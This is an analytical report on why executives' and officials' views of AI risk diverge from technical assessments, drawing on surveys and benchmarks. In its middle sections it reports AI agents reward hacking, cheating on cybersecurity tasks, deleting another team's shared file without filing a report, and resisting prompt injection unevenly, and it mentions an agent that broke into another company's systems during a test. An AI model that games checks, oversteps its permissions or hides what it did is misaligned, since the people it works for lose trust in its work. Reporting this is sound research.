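# Why decision makers' intuitions about which AI systems are risky diverge from technical assessments

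## What does it mean to call an AI system risky?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns in its training data and only partly from rules its developers wrote by hand. It combines a model, which is the trained network, with an interface, standing instructions, filters and sometimes tools for searching the web, running code or moving money. Examples include chatbots that answer questions, programs that read medical scans, and agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These systems fail in different ways and at very different rates, and nobody can examine all of them closely, so somebody has to choose which ones to examine that way.

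That choice usually falls to decision makers, meaning people who approve, buy, regulate or oversee AI systems without having to be technical specialists. An executive decides whether a product is released to customers, and a procurement officer decides which supplier wins a contract and what evidence it must provide. Legislators decide which uses a law covers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that over 100 experts helped to prepare for governments, mentions a South Korean act with requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors, a category that someone had to define. Even when specialists, the people who build, test or study AI systems or their risks, measure the risk, a more senior person may make the decision. Under the risk framework of the chip maker NVIDIA, a model that scores 4 on a five-step scale needs a detailed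 risk assessment and then approval from a business-unit leader.

### Chance, severity and exposure

Risk is the chance and the severity of harm, given how widely and in what setting people use a system. Where someone can put numbers on it, it reduces to a product:

*expected harm = probability of harm per use × severity of that harm × number of uses*

The last factor is exposure, which is easy to forget. In an invented example, a general chatbot answers 10 million queries a day and makes a harmful mistake in 0.01% of them, while a specialised tool that suggests drug doses runs 100 times a day and makes a harmful mistake in 5% of its runs. The chatbot makes 1,000 harmful mistakes a day and the tool makes 5, but anyone who compares only the error rates will call the tool riskier, because it is 500 times as likely to go wrong on each use.

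So far we have counted every mistake equally. Suppose that a typical chatbot mistake causes somebody an hour of trouble, and call that one unit of harm. If a mistake by the tool causes 200 units, each product causes 1,000 units of harm a day. The tool is the greater risk only if its mistakes cause more than 200 units each. A wrong dose that puts a patient in hospital could easily cause more than 1,000.

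| Invented example | Chatbot | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Harmful mistakes per use | 0.01% | 5% |
| Harmful mistakes per day | 1,000 | 5 |
| Daily harm if every mistake costs 1 unit | 1,000 | 5 |
| Daily harm if a tool mistake costs 1,000 units | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The number of uses and the rate of mistakes are matters of fact, even if they are hard to find out, but the severity of a mistake is only partly factual. Doctors can record what a wrong dose did to a patient, but deciding how many wasted hours are as bad as one hospital stay requires a value judgment. People also disagree about whether a thousand small harms are as bad as one harm a thousand times as large. Some give extra weight to disasters, either on reflection or out of dread, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary.

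The answer also depends on whose risk is being considered. A patient whose dose comes from the tool faces a 5% chance of harm, however few other patients use it. A regulator responsible for a whole country has reason to look at the total harm. The patient and the regulator can therefore rank the two products in opposite orders without either misreading the figures.

Many organisations use a coarser method, the risk matrix, which is a grid that sorts risks by likelihood and impact. Bengio and colleagues note that some AI developers include basic risk matrices in their safety frameworks. The grid has no separate axis for exposure, so a risk's rating can depend heavily on whether "likely" means per use or per day. In the invented case, the tool's mistake is more likely than the chatbot's per use but less frequent per day.

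### Where the figures come from

A technical assessment is a judgement of risk based on one or more of four kinds of evidence: tests of a system, records of incidents, validation on new data, and structured estimates by experts.

Testing is the most familiar way to assess risk. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. A red team plays the attacker and adapts its attempts to the system it is testing. Benchmarks measure failure rates, the first factor in the product, but only for the tasks in the set. Red-teaming finds examples, which can prove that a failure is possible but seldom show how common it is. A red team that finds no failures has not proved the system safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that bugs frequently escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources.

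Incident records start from harm that has already happened, which makes them good evidence on severity and poor evidence on rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents that users had posted in public. A language model rated the harm described as negligible in 40.7% of the complaints, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1% and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Nobody verified the reports, and nobody knows how many uses they came from. That number of complaints would be alarming out of ten thousand uses, but much less so out of ten billion. The published reports also come from sites where programmers and AI enthusiasts gather, so the collection probably misses harm to people who have never heard of those sites or who never noticed the harm.

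External validation means testing a system on data or in a setting that its developer did not choose, to find out whether a rate measured in the laboratory holds elsewhere. A program that reads scans well at the hospital that supplied its training images may do worse at a second hospital with different machines and patients. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study that did a similar kind of check on more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

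Events that have never happened have no records, and often there are no adequate tests for them. Investigators then turn to expert elicitation, a structured way to collect specialists' estimates. In a Delphi study, for instance, specialists give their answers, see the others' answers and revise their own. Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute about what AI will be able to do in the coming years. Elicitation can supply a number for any factor that nobody has measured, but the number is a judgement, and specialists often disagree.

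All four are weakest on exposure. Figures on how many people use a product, and for what, come from the company that runs it or the organisation that bought it, so a decision maker may well know more about exposure than any specialist.

### A model in a setting

Most of what determines the harm an AI system can do is left out when people call the model itself risky. The harm depends on the job the model is given, what it can access, and who can access it. The same model can answer questions about a shop's opening hours or issue refunds from the shop's bank account, where a mistake would lose the shop money instead of just being a nuisance. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A developer who offers a model only through a controlled online service has more ways to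 respond to misuse.

How risky a system is also depends on its instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as looking up a published solution online. The cheating rate was 33.0% under the first set and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. However, eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. A buyer who treated any one of these rates as a fixed property of a model would have been wrong about how it behaved under another prompt.

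Changes of style can also make a system riskier. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier may therefore raise its risk without any sign of this in the scores it relied on when buying the system. For this reason, some specialists prefer to write a safety case, which sets out step by step the reasons and evidence for thinking that a system is safe enough for one specific use and setting.

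### Similar products, different results

Products that look much alike to a buyer can differ greatly, even under identical conditions. The clearest recent evidence is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, opened in December 2026. One of its benchmarks tests for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the formal checks on a task while defeating the task's purpose. Gray Swan calls this cheating, a term that describes the agent's behavior without implying anything about its intentions.

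The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario the agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan has scores for 20 models, among them these:

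| Model (developer) | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Customers use all of these models through similar text boxes, and the brand is little help in telling them apart. Two of Google's models are almost 55 points apart, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Small gaps in the table are less reliable. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly down to the score of GPT-6.2 Sol and nearly up to that of Gemini 4 Neon. Uncertainty of that size could not close the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

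Gray Swan measured only one factor of risk, the probability, for one kind of failure. A run counts as cheating whether the shortcut wasted a minute or destroyed a colleague's work. The score also leaves out how many people use each model and what safeguards a buyer has. If the agent in the build-cache scenario had lacked permission to delete other teams' files, the same shortcut would have done no harm. Results also vary between testers and tasks. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, attempted to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one benchmark, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). That rate is higher than any in Gray Swan's table, and the cause may be the tasks, the model or both. Cheating is also difficult to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors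 and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheats, and avoids the problem by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect.

AI systems rank differently on other hazards. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to this, although they trailed the leaders on cheating. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the weakest, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 17% per attempt, so comparing two such percentages requires knowing how many attempts each one covers.

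Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that cheating on trivial tasks is a warning about serious ones. Anthropic's researchers have found some support for this, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Their result makes a high cheating score a reason for worry, but a bank cannot use it to predict how often the agent it is about to buy will cheat on the bank's own tasks. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

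### Mistaken, or weighing something else?

A decision maker whose judgement differs from a technical assessment may be mistaken, or may be weighing something the assessment left out. In the invented case, suppose that a hospital executive refuses the dosing tool and approves the chatbot, although the chatbot makes 200 times as many harmful mistakes a day. If she thinks that the tool errs in half its runs, or does not know how many people use the chatbot, she is mistaken about the facts, and figures could correct her. But she may consider a wrong dose a thousand times worse than a wasted hour, in which case her judgement should not be compared with a count of mistakes. She may be responsible for her own patients and not for the chatbot's millions of users. Or she may doubt that test results from elsewhere hold for her wards, and the medical study of 300,000 interactions gives her some grounds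 for that doubt.

She ranks the two products the same way in all of these cases, so a survey that records only rankings cannot distinguish the cases. It helps to give her the figures and see whether she changes her mind. If she does, she lacked information. Otherwise, she may have a reason that the assessment omits or may be holding on to a first impression, and it takes further questions to find out which.

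## Do executives see less risk in AI than their technical staff do?

On some questions they do. In two surveys from 2026, senior people were more confident than the technical staff below them that their organisation could handle AI risk. On other questions the difference disappears or reverses. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security software, advice or recruitment services, and almost all of it concerns AI in general. Nobody asked these executives to choose between two particular products, as the hospital executive in the invented case had to.

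### Where executives place AI among their risks

*Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, by Beasley, Branson and Pagach, reports on a broad survey with no security vendor behind it. In autumn 2025, North Carolina State University and an accountants' professional body asked 1,735 executives around the world how their organisations ranked generative AI, which produces text, images or code, among all their risks. The table leaves out a fourth answer, in which 30% of the whole sample said AI was on their organisation's list of risks but was not a top one.

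| Organisations (number of respondents) | Top-ten risk | Top concern outside the top ten | Not an important risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,735) | 23% | 23% | 24% |
| Revenue above $1 billion (263) | 28% | 28% | 16% |
| Revenue below $10 million (570) | 24% | 18% | 28% |
| Publicly traded (361) | 22% | 32% | 18% |
| Universities (56) | 28% | 37% | 13% |
| Federal and state government (137) | 21% | 21% | 20% |
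| Other non-profits (170) | 19% | 18% | 27% |
| AI already has a large effect on the business model (453) | 44% | 25% | 8% |

The largest organisations put AI in their top ten risks only slightly more often than the smallest, though far fewer of them dismissed it. The widest gap is between organisations that AI is already changing, where 69% called it a top-ten risk or a top concern, and the whole sample, where 46% did. This is consistent with risk growing with exposure. However, the same executives rated both AI's effect and its risk, and someone who thinks AI is important may rate both highly. The pattern also doesn't hold across regions, since North American executives reported the least effect on their business models but were the most likely to put AI in their top ten.

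Only 1% of these respondents were chief information or technology officers, while 20% were chief financial officers and 15% were controllers, who run a company's accounts. The survey is therefore good evidence of how finance and general managers rank AI, but it cannot show whether technical staff would rank it differently.

*Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities* (2026) shows which AI risks executives have in mind. NC State University's ERM Initiative ran the survey with Protiviti, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance. In September and October 2025, 1,540 board members and senior executives each picked three issues from a list of 14. Data and cybersecurity exposure and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems and work each drew 31%. Preparing staff to get value from AI followed at 29%, then failing to deploy AI as fast as competitors at 28%. Only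 21% chose poor decisions caused by misuse or inaccuracy, about the share each issue would get if respondents picked at random. Damage to the brand from errors, bias or misuse came last, at 13%.

Three of the top four answers concern getting too little out of AI, or getting it too late, whereas technical assessments such as Gray Swan's cheating tests measure what a system does wrong once it is running. The wording of the question partly explains the mismatch, because respondents were asked for their organisation's "most significant priorities regarding the impact of AI". An executive can think errors are dangerous and still rank integration as this year's top priority.

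### Chief executives, security chiefs and auditors

The same 1,540 people also scored the impact of 28 risks over the next two to three years, from 1 (no impact) to 5 (extensive impact). One was the emergence of new risks from implementing AI. Protiviti and NC State University ERM Initiative's *Near-Term Risks and Opportunities* (2025) breaks the scores down by job. The last column below shows the AI risk's rank among the 28, based on each group's average scores.

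| Position | Score for new risks from AI | Place among the group's own 28 risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officers | 3.43 | 5th |
| Chief audit executives | 3.39 | 4th |
| Chief executives | 3.02 | 11th |
| Chief information and technology officers | 3.00 | joint 6th |
| Chief information security officers | 2.99 | 3rd |
| Chief financial officers | 2.92 | 4th |
| Board members | 2.86 | 11th |

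Chief executives and technical chiefs gave almost identical raw scores, and only the risk and audit chiefs differed noticeably. This is partly because risk and audit chiefs tend to score everything high. Audit chiefs put 17 of the 28 risks in the survey's most serious band, while chief executives put eight there and board members two.

Security chiefs rank AI third among their risks and chief executives rank it eleventh, mostly because chief executives give higher scores to shortages of skilled people, labour costs and the economy. Chief executives do not think AI is less dangerous than their security chiefs do, but they rate more risks above it. The ranking may matter more than the score for deciding where money and attention go.

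### The gap between ranks

These surveys cover only the top of the organisation. In May 2026, Heimdal (2026), a company that sells security software, used the polling platform Pollfish to survey 1,000 IT professionals from entry level to the C-suite, half of them in the UK and half in the US. In the US, 29% of C-suite executives and vice-presidents said that their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who manage it. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%.

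Heimdal describes this as a divide within the same organisations, but its published method covers individual respondents and doesn't mention pairing executives with their own staff. The two groups may therefore work for different kinds of company. The UK gap, 18% against 11%, is statistically significant by the usual test only if the two groups together include roughly 300 or more of the 500 British respondents, who were spread over six ranks. Heimdal reported that both gaps were significant but not how many people in each rank had answered.

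A Heimdal adviser concluded that executives are far more confident "than the evidence supports", but that evidence is the opinion of other employees, since nobody inspected the controls. IT practitioners see problems that executives miss, but most of them run AI tools rather than build or test the models, so they are not quite specialists either. Even among the US executives, only 29% said the risk was under control.

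The closest repeat of the comparison comes from another interested party, Protiviti, which surveyed 863 people in February 2026 for *No AI Visibility, No Confidence* (2026). Among operational security and IT leaders, 45% said that AI had increased cyber threats significantly, compared with 30% of board members and C-suite executives. Confidence in security controls was also highest in the C-suite and lowest among operational teams. The analysis used answers from about 345 board members, executives and IT leaders, 150 of them in the board and C-suite group. Chance would rarely produce a 15-point gap between groups of that size. About a third of the C-suite respondents were chief technology or information officers, so the gap between general managers and technical staff may be larger than the figures suggest.

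Other comparisons give more mixed results. The World Economic Forum's *Preparedness paradox* summarises a poll of 500 chief executives and security chiefs in the US and UK, commissioned by the insurer AXIS. Of the chief executives, 67.1% trusted AI tools to help make cybersecurity decisions, against 58.6% of the security chiefs. In the UK, though, 74% of security chiefs were convinced that AI would pay off, against 69% of chief executives.

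In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, chief executives ranked weaknesses in AI systems higher among their cyber concerns than security chiefs did, the reverse of the usual pattern. Chief executives put AI weaknesses second, behind fraud, while security chiefs put ransomware first and supply chain disruption second. Among chief executives of the companies best able to withstand attacks, AI weaknesses came first. The survey reached 105 chief executives and 316 security chiefs, according to Computer Weekly.

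### Confidence in controls is a different judgement

Some of the disagreement comes from treating confidence in an organisation's controls as a judgement about how risky an AI system and its use are. A bank may think an AI agent that moves money is very dangerous and still be confident in its controls, because a clerk has to approve every payment. Similarly, among Protiviti's respondents, leaders whose organisations had a formal AI governance framework were more likely to call the rise in threats significant, and were also more confident that their controls could keep pace.

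Heimdal's 29% may therefore include executives who rate AI as highly risky. Heimdal's question did not name a system, so an executive could have been thinking of the company's customer chatbot and a practitioner of an agent with access to the customer database. Neither Heimdal's survey nor Protiviti's shows that executives and staff would consider different systems dangerous.

### Why the ranks might differ

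One explanation is that executives see less of what employees do with AI each day. Heimdal's UK figures offer some support, since 56% of teams with full visibility of AI use named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with none. But Heimdal compared teams rather than executives and staff, and teams that already feared leaks may have installed monitoring for that reason. In Protiviti's survey, organisations with more visibility had more confidence in their controls, so an executive who saw more might worry more about AI but also trust the organisation's defences more.

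Nor are executives strangers to the tools. La Fosse, a recruiter of technology staff, commissioned a survey of 2,020 UK tech workers that IT Brief UK's *C-suite seen as biggest source of workplace AI risk* (2026) describes. Of the C-suite respondents, 73% had uploaded confidential company data into AI tools, against 35% of intermediate staff. What executives may lack is sight of everybody else's use. (Whether personal use makes a system seem safer is a separate question.)

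Showing that executives are overconfident requires comparing their confidence with something other than another person's opinion. La Fosse found that 70% of C-suite executives were very confident in their own AI expertise, while only 27% of intermediate staff had confidence in their leaders' expertise, and either group could be wrong. EY (2025), a firm that sells advice on AI governance, came closer by asking 975 C-suite leaders in August and September 2025 to match the right controls to five AI risks. Only 12% got all five right, and chief risk officers did no better, at 11%, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. About a quarter of chief information and technology officers succeeded, according to DIGIT. These results show gaps in knowledge, but they show overconfidence only if the people who failed also felt sure of themselves.

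Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a survey sponsored by the Australian government, compares confidence and practice among 418 people responsible for AI in their organisations. While 58% were highly confident in their mechanisms for human control, only 23% had specific oversight and control measures in place. For testing and monitoring, the gap was 33 points. The practices were self-reported, and some organisations may rely on controls that the survey didn't list. Even so, this is the best evidence that decision makers overrate their safeguards. It does not explain the gap between executives and technical staff, because nobody asked their staff the same questions. Nor are all executives complacent. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers reported in Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), 87% wanted their controls improved.

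People in different jobs may also interpret the same question differently. A director may take "under control" to mean that the company has a policy, a budget and a named person in charge, while an administrator may think of the uploads that the filter failed to block last week. Pearl Meyer, a consultancy that advises on executive pay, found a similar split when it asked what makes a company ready to deploy AI. Fortune (2026) reports that 45% of directors put clear executive ownership among the top three factors, against 22% of C-suite respondents. Only 18% of directors chose data quality, infrastructure and security, against 49% of C-suite respondents. Similarly, 42% of audit chiefs in the survey of 1,540 chose weak governance and accountability as a leading AI issue, against 17% of board members. Both surveys compare senior people with one another, so the idea that executives and their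 staff differ in the same way is an inference.

Incentives are another possible explanation. In a Harris Poll for Dataiku, which sells software for building AI systems, 80% of chief executives said their job would be at risk by the end of 2026 if their AI strategy failed, as Fair Play Talks reported. People under that pressure have a motive to play down reasons for delay. In the survey of 1,540, private companies preparing to sell shares to the public named slow deployment, uncertain returns and building AI into their products as their top three AI issues, none of which concerns security. Yet EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) found chief executives more concerned than their C-suite colleagues, the opposite of what we would expect if pressure to adopt AI made executives less worried about risk.

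Staff have incentives too, since a security team that reports everything is under control weakens its case for more money. Hope may also affect the answers. Heimdal found that the most overloaded teams were the most optimistic about AI, with 59% of those in the US expecting it to reduce their workload.

The surveys only partly separate these explanations. The role scores show that people's jobs affect their answers even when everyone receives the same question, and Fifth Quadrant's figures show that a single group can be more confident than its practices justify. No survey measured executives' incentives and perceived risk together. Seeing more of how AI is used could make people worry, or worry could lead them to look more closely. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask executives and staff at the same company about the same named system, then show half of the executives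 records of how employees use it. If those executives moved towards their staff's view, not having seen this use would explain much of the gap. If the gap disappeared as soon as the question named a system, the two groups had probably been answering different questions. An independent audit of the controls would then show whose confidence was misplaced.

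## Do public officials rank AI risks as specialists do?

Public officials and specialists mostly agree on the top risks. US security officials and an international panel of specialists both rank disinformation and the use of AI as a weapon high. The specialists worry more about power becoming concentrated in a few hands. They also see the race to build AI as a danger in itself, while security officials fear falling behind in it. Unlike executives and security chiefs, officials and specialists have hardly ever answered the same questionnaires, so the wording of the questions may account for some of their agreement and disagreement.

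### A specialist ranking

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest specialist ranking, based on a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at companies that build the most advanced models.

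The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, the expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the years 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The study had three rounds, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, they saw the ratings and one another's reasons.

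The mean severity of a risk is the average level, weighted by those points. An expert who gives 20 points to catastrophic, 30 to severe, 30 to substantial, 15 to minor and 5 to negligible produces a mean of 3.45, which is about the score of the five most severe risks.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
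| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapon design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, and "false information" covers unintended errors.

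The order within the table means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth and the intervals overlap. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, so the table is closer to a large group of serious risks than to a clear ranking.

The order in the table also depends on the assumption that governments and companies add no new safeguards. When the experts assumed cheap, practical ones, the chance for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, while environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed above 10%, as did dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation. An official who expects safeguards and a specialist who expects none could therefore rank the risks differently even if they agreed about everything else.

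### What security practitioners fear

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals.

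Each respondent ranked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72% of respondents. Automated disinformation came next at 51%, followed by security weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI, at 39% each.

These officials are unusually well informed about AI. About 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Many study AI risks for a living and would count as specialists. The researchers found them through professional networks and referrals, and acknowledge that the sample may over-represent people who already think AI is an important policy issue. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI until scientists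 broadly agree that it is safe.

The two groups also overlap. Tkeshelashvili co-authored the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors sat on its panel. Some of the agreement between the rankings may therefore come from people in the same professional circle, and officials who have never worked on AI can't be assumed to agree as closely.

### Where the lists agree and differ

The severity scores are a poor match for the practitioners' question, but Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, which is much closer to what the practitioners did.

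| Place | Security practitioners: threats to US national security | Specialists: top concerns for 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Misuse by adversaries, 72% | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% |
| Second | Automated disinformation, 51% | Power centralisation, 23.5% |
| Third | Security weaknesses in AI systems; people ceding agency to AI, 39% each | Disinformation and influence, 22.1% |
| Next | Other threats, below 39% | Loss of a shared reality; dangerous capabilities, 21.6% each |

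The specialists' percentages are lower partly because their categories were narrow. Someone picking three risks out of 24 at random has a 12.5% chance of choosing any given one. A broad option also collects votes that narrower ones would split. The specialists' list, for example, divided disinformation between deliberate influence campaigns and the loss of a shared reality, which covers personalised misinformation that leaves people unable to agree on facts. Between 22% and 44% of specialists chose at least one of these, depending on how many chose both. The top of that range is not far below the practitioners' 51%.

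Practitioners do, however, seem to focus more than specialists on misuse by hostile people with powerful tools. At most 48% of specialists chose weapons or dangerous capabilities, well short of the 72% for practitioners. But the question encouraged this difference by asking about threats to national security, a phrase that will make a defence official think of adversaries before discrimination in hiring.

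The two groups differ most clearly on concentrated power, which ranked second among the specialists' concerns but was not among the practitioners' four leading threats. Several practitioners did raise it in their written comments, describing a government that depends on a few technology companies and lacks the staff to check those companies' claims. They treated it as a problem of procurement and expertise, whereas the Delphi category is about who gains wealth and control across a whole society.

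Specialists and practitioners also see the AI race from different positions. Specialists rated competition between developers and states among the most severe risks, while practitioners ranked the erosion of US technological superiority by rival AI systems third among their military worries. Specialists could not have ranked falling behind, because it was not among the panel's 24 risks. Practitioners were split on speed, with 29% leaning towards faster development, 32% towards safety and 38% wanting a balance. Just over half (54%) expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the US and China. Defence officials, unlike academics, are responsible for their country's relative strength, so they have a reason to weigh the race differently without misjudging any system.

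A little evidence suggests that officials are more alarmed than specialists about the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons. Of about two dozen practitioners who answered a survey question on the subject, most with a background in weapons of mass destruction, a third said that AI already meaningfully raises the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon. Another 37% expected it to within two or three years. Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said at the survey's launch that this was more agreement than she hears from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

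That is one person's impression, but the practitioners' comments suggest why laboratory scientists might be calmer. Some respondents argued that designing a pathogen is the easy part, and that the difficulty of growing, storing and spreading it stops most attackers. People who have tried to grow organisms in a laboratory know that difficulty firsthand. Security officials may know more about who would want to carry out such an attack.

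### How far the question moves the answer

The specialists' rankings by concern and by severity also differ from each other. Both have power centralisation, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks in the top five. Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five only by severity, and the two forms of manipulated information only by concern. Overreliance, which means trusting or depending on AI systems too much, ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity.

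Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. Everybody chose top concerns from the full list, but only people with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity, so vivid risks outside an expert's field may have attracted votes. Alternatively, the experts may care about harms that the severity scale misses. The scale covers ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy, and neither emotional dependence nor the loss of human skills fits well into any of them. An expert who feared those outcomes could pick overreliance as a top concern but had no obvious way to score it as severe.

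Whichever explanation is right, overreliance moved twelve places out of 24 within a single panel because the question and the people answering it changed. Officials and specialists differ in both respects, and in the list of options as well. A gap of a few places between their rankings is therefore weak evidence that they see AI differently. (How much specialists disagree with one another, and whether their estimates deserve to be the standard, is a question for later.)

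### Losing control

The practitioners also estimated the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, but the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered towards both ends of the scale, so few people gave an estimate near the median. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili told the launch audience that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control, but a median of 33% does not support that.

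The wording may explain part of the spread. "Outside human control" could mean an agent briefly escaping its test environment or a permanent loss of human authority. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI published its account of an agent that broke into another company's systems during a test. Someone who read the question the first way would now say that the event has already happened.

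Most respondents distinguish loss of control from disaster. Only 26% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher. Even so, of the 56 people who gave both an estimate and the highest risk they thought society should accept, 45% put the estimate in a higher range than their limit and 16% put it in the same range. Respondents outside this group did not give a usable pair of answers, often because they were too unsure to name a limit.

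Comparing these figures with the Delphi panel's does not show which group is more worried. The panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. Its definition of catastrophic harm includes a $100 billion loss, a far lower bar than 10 million deaths, which raises its estimate. Its deadline is also 20 years earlier, which lowers the estimate.

Timelines allow a somewhat better comparison. The practitioners' median guess for systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. Most thought systems well beyond human ability would follow, typically about five years later, although twenty people said this would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. However, one of the two forecasts they cite is for a "weakly general" system,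 presumably an easier milestone, so the views may be less similar than the dates suggest. Officials and forecasters can also agree on when a technology will arrive but disagree about its dangers.

### Officials who do not work on AI

Town councillors and state legislators are more typical non-specialist decision makers than a former National Security Council director, but the evidence on them is older. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed random samples of elected county, city and township officials, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

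Across both years, 83% of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050. Smaller majorities expected more misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%) and more political polarisation (59%). On local jobs, 48% expected fewer and 17% expected more. The security practitioners and the Delphi panel also worry about misinformation.

Surveillance, the local officials' most common expectation, has no separate entry in the specialists' list because the Delphi panel's category of disinformation and influence includes it. Among the security practitioners, 52% wanted a firm prohibition on AI in mass surveillance, the lowest support for any of the limits they considered. However, the 83% figure measures how many local officials thought surveillance would grow. It is weak evidence of how bad they thought this would be, since an official who wants more cameras downtown could have given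 the same answer.

The local officials' answers can't show that they worry less than specialists about weapons or cyberattacks, because none of the 17 questions about AI's effects mentioned either. The closest question was about war between great powers, which 56% of the officials thought AI would make more likely.

In 2022, 37% of the local officials surveyed thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be positive and 35% thought it would be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT for this change. Because opinion shifted so much in one year, the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what local officials think at the end of 2026.

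Just over half of these officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI (52% in the researchers' summary, 54% in the detailed results). Most (57%) also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which may be why they had not prepared. The security practitioners are close to the opposite case, and treating either group as typical of officials would be misleading.

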